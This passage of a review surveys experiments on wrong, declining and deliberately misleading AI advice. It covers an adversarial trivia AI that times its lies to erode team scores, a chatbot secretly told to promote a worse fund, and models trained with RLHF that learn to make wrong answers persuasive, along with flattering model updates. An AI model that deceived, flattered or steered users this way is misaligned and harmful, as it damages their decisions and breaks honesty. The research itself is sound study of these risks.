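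Participants in the diagram experiment also learned about every failure. At work, people may learn the right answer to a hard case months later or never, so the errors they notice will mostly be on easy cases. If people aren't much worried by those errors, they may correct them and keep following the advisor on hard cases, where they can't check its advice.

The people who judged defendants, dates and faces did think less of an advisor that failed on easy cases. This may be because they had just answered each case themselves and knew how easy it was, whereas the people who watched the diagram tool never had to draw anything. Anthis and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that people may not mind an AI that fails on easy tasks as long as they can tell when it will fail. People readily rely on calculators, for example, even though calculators can't do most of what humans find easy.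 The diagram tool's failures followed a simple pattern that people could notice within ten attempts. Anthis and colleagues propose testing errors with a less obvious pattern.

### How much rests on a single task

The best-supported claim is that wrong advice can lower people's accuracy less on tasks they find hard. This follows almost arithmetically, because they would get fewer of those tasks right without advice. It explains why people in the trip-planning and low-confidence experiments could do so badly after wrong advice without the advice having made them much worse. Fairly broad evidence also shows that people follow advice more readily when they find a task hard or feel unsure. This evidence comes from experiments with crowd pictures, drone targets and the three tasks that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used, although the advisors' reputations complicate that last result.

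The evidence for the other claims is weaker. Only the research with crowd pictures suggests that people stop distinguishing good advice from bad when a task is hard. The evidence that errors on easy tasks put people off no more than errors on hard ones comes from research on one diagram tool, and the experiment with defendants, dates and faces suggests the opposite. Experiments on complexity give mixed results, and the only one that allows a comparison with people's first answers found almost no harm.

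No experiment described here directly tested whether the loss is largest at medium difficulty. A good test would give people wrong advice on randomly chosen questions, from very easy to very hard, and include a group that answers without advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' data on a randomly wrong advisor come close, because the researchers know how often people get each of the 150 cases right alone. Sorting the wrong advice by how often people get the case right alone would show how h and w change together.

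## Experiments in which the advisor gets worse or is taken away

In most of the experiments so far, the advisor was about as good at the end as at the beginning. A real system can work well for months and then fail, for instance after a faulty update. Its users may at first treat its advice the same way they did before the failure. Liu points out that a habit of following advice can be sensible while the advice is reliable but become harmful when it no longer is.

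Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much an advisor's past accuracy affects its influence. In one of their experiments, students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student was very sure of. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot talked 67% out of their right answer if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong before.

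### How a good record hides a failure

People may be slow to notice that an advisor has got worse even if they learn from experience in a textbook way. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for what someone should believe about an AI's accuracy after seeing some of its answers:

believed accuracy = (S × p + right answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

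Here p is the accuracy the person expected at the start, and S is the number of observed answers that this expectation is worth.

Suppose someone expects an AI to be 80% accurate and gives that expectation the weight of ten answers. They then see 20 answers, 16 of them right, so their estimate stays at 80%. If the AI's accuracy now drops to 20% and it gets two of the next ten answers right, the formula puts their estimate at 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. If the AI had instead been 20% accurate from the start and got two of its first ten answers right, their estimate would be 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. A person who is right 60% of the time alone and can't judge individual recommendations would still follow the AI in the first case but ignore it in the second.

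The formula assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes, so old successes count as much as recent failures. Someone who gave more weight to recent answers would notice a failure sooner, but would also abandon good advisors after a run of bad luck.

### A chess advisor that suddenly fails

The chess experiment mentioned earlier tested a sudden change. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final move. They immediately learned whether the final move was advantageous, and won or lost five points accordingly. Good suggestions were the best move a chess engine could find, and bad ones were the engine's seventh choice, which always put the player at a disadvantage.

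For half of the players, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other half had the poor advisor first and the good one afterwards. Liu's reanalysis shows what happened to the group whose advisor got worse:

| Puzzles | Advisor's accuracy | Players' final moves that were good |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

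Someone who copied every suggestion would have dropped from about 80% to about 20%. Right after the change, the players did no better than that.

Liu found that the moves players chose before seeing the suggestion did not get worse relative to the other group's first moves (p = 0.670). Harder puzzles or tiredness would have made these first moves worse too, so the damage came between the first move and the final one, when players saw the suggestion.

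This comparison shows that the change in advice caused the fall in accuracy, but not how much of the fall came from following bad suggestions. Some of it came from losing good advice. For example, if players were right 35% of the time on their own, switching the advisor off would have lowered their accuracy from about 70% to 35%. Only the further fall to 21% would be harm from following bad suggestions.

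The players partly adapted. Their accuracy rose by 12 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 19) between the first five puzzles after the change and the last five. But of the 48 players who had got at least 30% right before the change, only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of their earlier accuracy. That standard is demanding because they had a good advisor before the change, and a player who learned to ignore the AI completely would have returned only to their unaided accuracy. Five puzzles are also very few for judging whether an individual has recovered.

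Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied players who got feedback after every move. The players' confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions, and they often blamed themselves for bad results. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that the AI's poor performance also lowered players' self-confidence. Even with this feedback, a player could therefore follow a bad suggestion, lose points, feel less capable and become more likely to follow the next one.

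The feedback may have encouraged this, because players learned whether their final move was good but not whether their first move would have been better. A player who gave up a winning move for a losing suggestion saw only that they had made a bad move.

### A gradual and temporary decline

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied advice that got worse in steps and then recovered. In four laboratory and online experiments run by Paderborn University, 131 people sorted images into two categories. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then did it again at least a day later with what they believed was AI advice.

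The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last 72. The researchers measured performance with d′, which describes how well people tell two categories apart. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% right and 2 to about 84%.

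Average d′ was 2.0 before the decline, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. The fall was much smaller than in the chess experiment, which is unsurprising since the advice was still right 60% of the time on average during the decline. People had scored 0.95 alone in the first session, so they did better with declining advice than with none, although practice may explain some of the difference.

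The harm is clearer on the images where the advice was wrong. On those, d′ was 0.28, not far above guessing. When wrong advice contradicted an answer that participants had got right in the first session, they followed it 35% of the time. When correct advice contradicted an earlier wrong answer, they followed it 74% of the time. They distinguished good advice from bad much better than the art and dermatology participants did, but this comparison overstates their ability, because some would have corrected their earlier mistakes without advice after practising in the meantime.

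Participants also rated their trust and distrust five times during the second session. The first drop in the advice's accuracy, to 75%, had little effect on either rating. By the end of the decline, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Yet people went back to using the advice as before, and because it was good again, their performance recovered fully. A user who reports less trust in a system after a bad period may therefore still be following it.

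Peters and Scharlau had expected people to get better at rejecting wrong advice after seeing so much of it. People would then have performed better after the decline than before it, but they didn't.

Telling people to be sceptical didn't help either. Before the second session, about half of the participants were told to use the advice cautiously, rely on their intuition to spot errors and decide for themselves when to follow it. The others were told that the AI generally did well but could make mistakes, and that they should use it. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. Wrong advice hurt both groups about equally, and right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less. Only one of the four experiments showed any benefit from the instruction to be sceptical.

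### Errors that remain after the advisor is gone

Removing a faulty advisor stops the bad advice, but people may have changed while they were using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a measure of this, which they call the skilling effect:

skilling effect = results without the algorithm, after using it − results without the algorithm, having never used it

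Both results come from the same point in time. If higher results are better, a negative effect means that using the algorithm has left people worse at working alone. Researchers rarely design trials that could measure this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with repeated exposure at all.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports experiments of this kind. Participants looked at simulated tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the other half it was negative. Everyone practised until they could apply their rule.

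Some participants then saw an AI's diagnosis with each sample. The AI was always wrong on samples that were 40% dark and 60% light, and right on all the others. In the first two experiments, it was right on 50 of the 60 samples.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI got 2.2 of the ten critical samples wrong on average, and those without it got 0.7 wrong. The second and third experiments, with about 200 online participants each, added a phase in which people who had used the AI worked alone. The table gives the error rates on the critical samples:

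| | People who had not used the AI | People using the AI | The same people after losing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 6%, then 5% | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 3 | 7% | 37% | 33% |

In the second experiment, the skilling effect was about 13 extra errors per 100 critical samples. In the third, people made only slightly fewer errors without the AI than with it, and the difference could have been due to chance. People who had never used the AI judged the samples correctly more than 90% of the time, so the samples themselves were not confusing.

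The AI's error also affected how participants classified samples it had never diagnosed. After losing the AI, participants saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet used it.

Practising alone first didn't protect participants from the AI's bad advice. In the third experiment, half of the participants worked without the AI before they got it. They made errors on 7% of the critical samples without the AI and 37% with it, the same rate as people who had it from the start. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough to prevent errors either. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 80.7% of participants in the third.

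Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may need time to start examining samples carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its diagnoses. The second explanation fits better with the lack of improvement in the third experiment and with the spread to evenly balanced samples. Adopting the new rule may even have been sensible for some participants, who had only a short instruction about Lindsay Syndrome and could have concluded that the AI had found an exception to that instruction.

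That would be less likely with a real disease and a trained doctor. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the task was a simplified simulation, but argue that it isolates basic psychological processes because nobody's prior expertise could affect the results. But it also meant participants had very little knowledge of their own to rely on. The phase without the AI came straight after the phase with it, so the experiments can't show whether people would still make the errors a week or a year later.

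Some related evidence comes from different tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that interacting with a biased AI made people more biased when they judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduce inherited errors. It also mentions a case study of clinicians whose decisions shifted after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, which makes it more plausible that professionals can pick up a system's tendencies, good or bad.

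### Why recovery depends on feedback

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a bad advisor without being told the right answers. Their first two experiments were almost identical, except that students in the first learned the correct answer after each conversation and students in the second did not. The last question was one on which the student had been unsure, and the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often it changed their mind:

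| Chatbot's first four answers | Students with feedback | Students without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, students were more careful, but the chatbot with the worst record still persuaded 61% of them. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were.

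Different students took part in the two experiments at different times, so the third experiment, in which the chatbot argued against right answers that students were very sure of, assigned feedback at random. Without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 38% of students if it had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%, as noted earlier.

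Feedback therefore protected students from the chatbot with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to the one with a good record, because they learned to act on the record. This is usually wise, but it fails when a good advisor starts giving bad advice. Users who have checked a system and found it reliable may be especially vulnerable when it first goes wrong. Feedback that continues after the change protects them.

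Feedback can show that an advisor is wrong without showing why. In the first experiment, students whose chatbot was consistently wrong rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. The cause affects how to respond, because a fault might be repaired, but a malicious advisor could resume giving good advice to win back trust.

People also have to act on the feedback they get. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did grammar, travel-planning and picture-question tasks with an AI. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave the same rating as before. They were more likely to change their rating when the outcome surprised them more, and the changes were about as large as they should be under the formula given earlier.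 The unchanged ratings suggest that a few bad outcomes can have little visible effect on what people expect from an AI, though some participants may have learned something and rounded a small change away or not bothered to adjust the scale.

Feedback may also help people keep their confidence independent of an AI's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the confidence an AI expresses, and that immediate feedback on whether decisions were right weakens this effect. According to NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us*, the AI's influence can continue after the AI is no longer involved.

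People rarely get such prompt and clear feedback outside experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, so they struggle to spot errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Outcomes also have many causes, so someone who fails to get a job can't easily tell whether the AI's advice on the application was the reason. Some questions, such as disputes about history or relationships, never get a definite answer.

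Even a moderate delay in feedback can lead to many mistakes. Suppose an advisor starts giving bad advice to a doctor who makes 20 decisions a day and learns each outcome after 30 days. The doctor will make 600 decisions before seeing the first outcome that could reveal the problem. If the bad advice lowers the doctor's accuracy by ten percentage points, the doctor will make about 60 extra mistakes in that time.

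In some jobs, the decision determines whether the decision-maker gets feedback. A lender who approves a bad loan will eventually see the borrower default, but one who follows wrong advice and rejects a reliable applicant will usually never find out that the applicant would have repaid.

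## Experiments with advisors designed to mislead

In most of the experiments so far, the advisor's errors did not depend on the user. The chess advisor that got worse after 20 puzzles would have made the same bad suggestions to a player who trusted it and to one who had stopped following its advice. A malicious advisor could adapt its advice to each user, which might make it more harmful than a broken advisor that is wrong equally often.

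### What intent adds to error

A deceptive advisor can choose which cases to get wrong. The person in the earlier example is right 70% of the time alone, and accepts half of the useful corrections and 30% of the wrong ones. With an advisor that is wrong on 20 out of 100 cases, chosen at random, this person gets about 78 right.

Now suppose the advisor makes all 20 errors on cases that the person would get right but feels unsure about, and the person accepts the wrong advice on 60% of them, losing 12 right answers. The advisor is then right on all 30 cases that the person would get wrong, and the person accepts 15 of those corrections. The person ends up with 73 right answers, about five fewer than before the errors were moved but still more than they would get alone.

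An advisor's ability to choose when to be wrong matters more if some decisions are much more important than others. If one decision in 100 matters as much as the other 99 combined, an advisor that makes one error at random has a 1% chance of getting that decision wrong, while a malicious advisor could make its one error there every time.

A deceiver can also choose the argument most likely to persuade. This advantage over an honest but faulty system may be small, because language models write fluent explanations for their accidental errors too.

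Finally, a deceiver has reason to protect its credibility by giving good advice until a wrong answer would do the most damage. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who received feedback were much easier to mislead if the chatbot had been right before. But good advice also helps the user. Miller and colleagues point out that a hostile chess advisor that wins trust by suggesting strong moves may put the player in a good enough position to win without further help.

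### An AI teammate that chose when to be wrong

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a strategy of this kind on 25 teams of three university students. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. The students first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and discussed the question. Each student divided points among the three teammates and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer, and the team scored the points that went to whoever was right. The students then learned the correct answer and could see whether the AI had been right.

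For the first 10 rounds, the AI was 75% accurate. For the last 15, it predicted how the team would divide its points after a right or wrong answer, and gave whichever answer it expected to do more damage over the coming rounds. The students didn't know it was working against them.

The researchers built two versions of this AI. One predicted the students' trust with a formula from psychology, in which successes raise trust and failures lower it. The other used a small neural network trained on how people had behaved in the game. The 13 teams that faced the neural-network version scored significantly lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first 10 (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the formula version also scored lower, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

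Teams gave the AI's answers fewer points as they saw it fail, most clearly with the neural-network version. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late, after the AI had done significant harm. The teams also did not learn to give more points to their best member or fewer to their worst.

As with the chess players whose advisor got worse, part of the drop in score comes from losing a good advisor. Suppose students are right 40% of the time and give the AI's answers 40% of their points. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, they earn 54% of the available points. If the AI's accuracy falls to 30%, they earn 36%. They would earn 40% with no AI, so only 4 of the 18 percentage points lost are harm from having the AI on the team.

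The experiment also can't show how much the strategy mattered, because an AI that had simply become less accurate would have lowered the scores too. The neural-network version did significantly more damage than the formula version (p < 0.05), which might mean that it timed its wrong advice better. But the two versions had somewhat different objectives and may not have been wrong equally often.

Musaffar and colleagues believe their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world. It depends on accurate information about who has been right, which is available in a trivia game but often delayed or ambiguous at work. They also tested it over only 15 rounds, and people may behave differently over longer periods. But they suggest that bad advice could do more harm where users don't get immediate feedback, since people would take longer to become suspicious.

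### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

An advisor that a person consults only once has no track record to protect and has to rely on its arguments. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an online experiment in which people chose between two providers of a fund that tracked an invented stock index. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then learned that one provider charged 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

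If the index stays flat, an investor who pays in 50 units gets back 43.7 from the first provider and 42.7 from the second. An investor who pays in 100 gets back 89.2 from the first and 91.2 from the second. The first provider is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and the second for anyone who invests more. This is true however the index performs, so each participant had one right choice, whatever their attitude to risk.

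Some participants chose alone, while others chatted with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Hidden instructions specified a randomly chosen provider for the chatbot to promote but not what arguments to use. In a separate test without those instructions, the model identified the better provider 99% of the time, so it was generally able to recognize when it was promoting the worse one.

| Advisor | Investors | Right choices when the advisor promoted the better provider | Right choices when the advisor promoted the worse provider |
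|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a stated interest | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay person | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid financial professional | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors chose the better provider. The chatbot with no stated interest raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If it had promoted each provider half the time, about 61% of investors would have chosen correctly, slightly fewer than without advice.

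Bad advice reduced accuracy most among the investors who were most accurate without it. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, compared with 48.4% when the chatbot with no stated interest promoted the worse provider. Among those who invested less, the figures were 28.1% and 15.8%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 39 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second, but both drops were roughly 45% of the group's accuracy without advice. This fits the earlier point that people with more right answers have more to lose. But the first group may not have understood the problem much better, because anyone in that group who simply picked the lower percentage fee would have been right.

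The human advisors earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. The bank's chatbot moved significantly more people towards the promoted provider than lay advisors did, whether that provider was the better or the worse one. Professional advisors came closer to matching the chatbot. When they promoted the worse provider, the investors they advised did slightly better than those the chatbot advised, but the difference could be due to chance.

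The chatbot may have been more persuasive because it argued better. The chatbot and the human advisors exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, and both talked mostly about fees. But when GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, the chatbot's averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. The chatbot itself ran on GPT-5 mini, but ratings by another company's model gave similar results. Greubel and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative, partly because investors may also have trusted advice from an AI more than advice from a human.

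Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. But they did not know which choice would earn the bonus, so they could not tell whether the chatbot was promoting the better provider or the worse one. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a disclosure that names the product on which the bank earns more.

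Investors who received bad advice were almost as satisfied with it as those who received good advice. In the group with no stated interest, average satisfaction was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the worse provider and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. A company that relied on complaints to find bad advice might therefore miss much of it.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

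In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how much people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. They showed 205 people 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. Each came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in different styles, and the researchers removed those that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their trust was based on.

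The study's measure of misplaced trust, the trust miscalibration gap, is

gap = average trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations − average trust in right answers

A person who can tell right answers from wrong ones has a large negative gap. A gap of zero means people trust both equally.

People said they had relied on the explanation for about 65% of their ratings. In those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference of 0.06 that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76, a difference of 1.29.

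The first pair of figures overstates how gullible people were overall, because it leaves out the ratings for which they used their own knowledge. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An average of 4.53 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, so people didn't have great confidence in the wrong answers, though they had little more in the right ones.

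On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones (an average of 3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers about 0.2 points more. This supports the finding from the crowd-picture experiment that people become worse at telling good advice from bad when a task is hard. People also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76), but trusted them much less than right ones in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98).

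The most trusted wrong explanations resembled neutral expert writing and often cited statistics or sources. Flattery and emotional language generally worked less well. Average trust fell only slightly during the experiment, from about 4.9 to 4.5, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong.

Fan and colleagues measured trust but did not ask people to answer the questions themselves, so the results can't show how many of people's right answers the explanations would have changed. The study also compared wrong answers only with right ones, so it can't show whether the explanations were more misleading than those a model gives when it makes an honest mistake.

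Explanations can change decisions as well as trust. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled how people combine an AI's recommendations with its explanations, then used the model to alter the explanations and steer people towards particular decisions. The altered explanations worked on several tasks, and people often noticed nothing unusual about them.

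### Chess players with lying advisors

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* suggested giving a chess player both friendly and hostile AI advisors. A few chess enthusiasts later tried something similar with human advisors, in a game described in the November 2023 blog post *Deception Chess*. A fairly weak player called Alex played against a chess program while three stronger players gave advice in a group chat. Alex knew that two of the advisors wanted the program to win, but not which two.

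Alex won, but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest advisor. This liar had given almost only good advice, planning to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the chance never came. The liar also made up an objection to one move, but the objection turned out to be correct and may have saved Alex from losing. The honest advisor recommended a winning move that looked like a risky sacrifice, and Alex didn't play it. Miller and colleagues had predicted this problem, writing that a friendly advisor may need to suggest moves that look strong as well as are strong.

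Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of working out who was lying, and avoided positions that looked risky. Judging moves requires some skill, and the player in the second game, a beginner whose advisors were much stronger, could not do it as well. The beginner lost after running short of time and following a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, which the honest advisor had called a terrible blunder.

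The organiser held only these two games, so they are anecdotes. They show that a person can benefit from a group of advisors without knowing which ones are honest, and that a liar can defeat an honest advisor in an argument, but they can't show how often either happens. Neither player faced the same program without advice, and the two games differed in the skill of everyone involved.

### Whether deception does more harm than honest error

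To test whether deliberate deception is worse than honest error, researchers would need to compare two advisors that are wrong equally often, one of which chooses its errors strategically. The closest experiment studied the opposite aim, making people ignore a good advisor.

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with help from an image classifier that was 96% accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs so that the classifier would get them wrong. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others chose photographs on which people were likely to feel sure of their own answer. The classifier was right on all of the last ten photographs, so anyone who rejected its advice on these made a mistake.

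On those last ten, people who had seen the classifier fail on photographs they felt sure about agreed with it less often than people who had seen it fail at random (p = 0.031). But the effect was small, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the classifier's answer when it contradicted their first one. This is weak evidence that an attacker can do more damage by choosing which photographs the classifier gets wrong. Every participant saw five errors, so the experiment also can't show how much people would have relied on a classifier that nobody had attacked.

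Someone who wants people to accept wrong answers may find it hard to choose which cases to give wrong advice on. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people followed wrong advice most readily on hard cases, but errors on those cases reduced their accuracy less than randomly placed errors did. An attacker would do better to target cases that people get right but feel unsure about, which none of the advisors in that experiment did.

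The fund experiment also lacks a comparison with a chatbot that was mistaken but not deceptive. A chatbot that had miscalculated the fees might have argued for the worse provider just as persuasively, and investors would have lost the same amount. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI-assisted decisions, argues that research has overlooked how people's reliance on an AI changes as they work with it. Those changes would make an ordinary fault more harmful only by chance, but a deceiver could exploit them deliberately.

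These experiments show that deliberately bad advice can do great harm, but they don't show that it does more harm than honest errors made equally often. Deception could still be much worse in practice, because a real attacker could save the bad advice for the most important decision, while most of the experiments gave every question similar importance. A better test would make a few questions worth far more than the rest and compare three groups. Two groups would have advisors with the same error rate, one that makes its errors at random and one that chooses where to make them. The third would answer without advice, to show how much harm each advisor did.

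## How deployment faults produce bad advice

An advisor can also become consistently misleading by accident, even if its model did well in the developer's tests. Some deployment faults cause random errors across all kinds of cases, while others make the advice wrong every time on one kind of case and don't affect the rest.

### Training towards the wrong goal

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the scoring system rates bad answers highly, the model learns to give them reliably.

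Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an extreme case at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a text in a style that people would rate highly. Its score was

score = r − βD

The model was meant to maximise r − βD, where r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary language, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. A programming error reversed the sign of this whole score, which alone would have given −r + βD and rewarded gibberish. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to maximise −r − βD by writing fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

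Anyone who read one of these texts would have known something was wrong. A reversed classifier that answers "benign" or "malignant" would be harder to spot, because each answer looks normal on its own.

Bad training data can also reverse a scoring model's preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a modern scoring model on 1,000 harmful examples from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven other areas. The researchers used harmful examples on purpose, and nobody has reported this failure in a deployed system.

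A milder fault reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

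Advice that always agrees with the user is wrong whenever the user is wrong, so its errors are consistent. RAIR and RSR would not detect these errors, because they only count cases where the advice contradicts the person's first answer. Someone whose accuracy would rise from 70% to 78% with a good advisor would stay at 70% with one that always agrees, and might become more confident in their mistakes.

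### Whether training on approval makes wrong answers convincing

Training a model on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may teach it to persuade people even when it is wrong, if raters can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one. This would be a worse problem than flattery.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers recruited 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The judges had three minutes per question and ten per program.

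| Task and source of the reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of their wrong outputs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. In the second row, people did worse than random guessing after training. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the tests people wrote to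 check it.

However, the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the scoring model never received the passage each question was about. The answering model received only the start of the passage, and in about 86% to 88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, so they could learn little except persuasion.

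Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the first row of the table with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the other two settings or the tests with people.

The original experiment still shows that people found the trained models' errors harder to catch. But it is weaker evidence about RLHF in general than about training in which neither the model nor the scorer has the information needed to be right. That information could also be missing by accident, for instance if the software cuts off a document that is too long for the system.

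Rewarding what raters like can also make a model's output more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters favoured summaries copied from the original article, probably because copying is quick to check. One of their models learned to copy whole sentences, and its summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 online posts and 29 of 30 news articles, up from 6 of 30 for each before training.

Wen and colleagues used models that are now several generations old. A newer experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), found that people judged more AI answers to be correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. But it had only 25 people per condition and did not compare models before and after approval training. It is still unknown how much more persuasive such training makes a current model's errors.

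### Patients unlike those in the training data

The patterns a model learns from its training data may not hold elsewhere. The classifier in the radiography experiment, for instance, did little better than guessing on X-rays from a new hospital.

In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

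The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. About 7% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the probability of sepsis. These figures imply that the alerts caught only about a third of cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of the same model elsewhere, with results ranging from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

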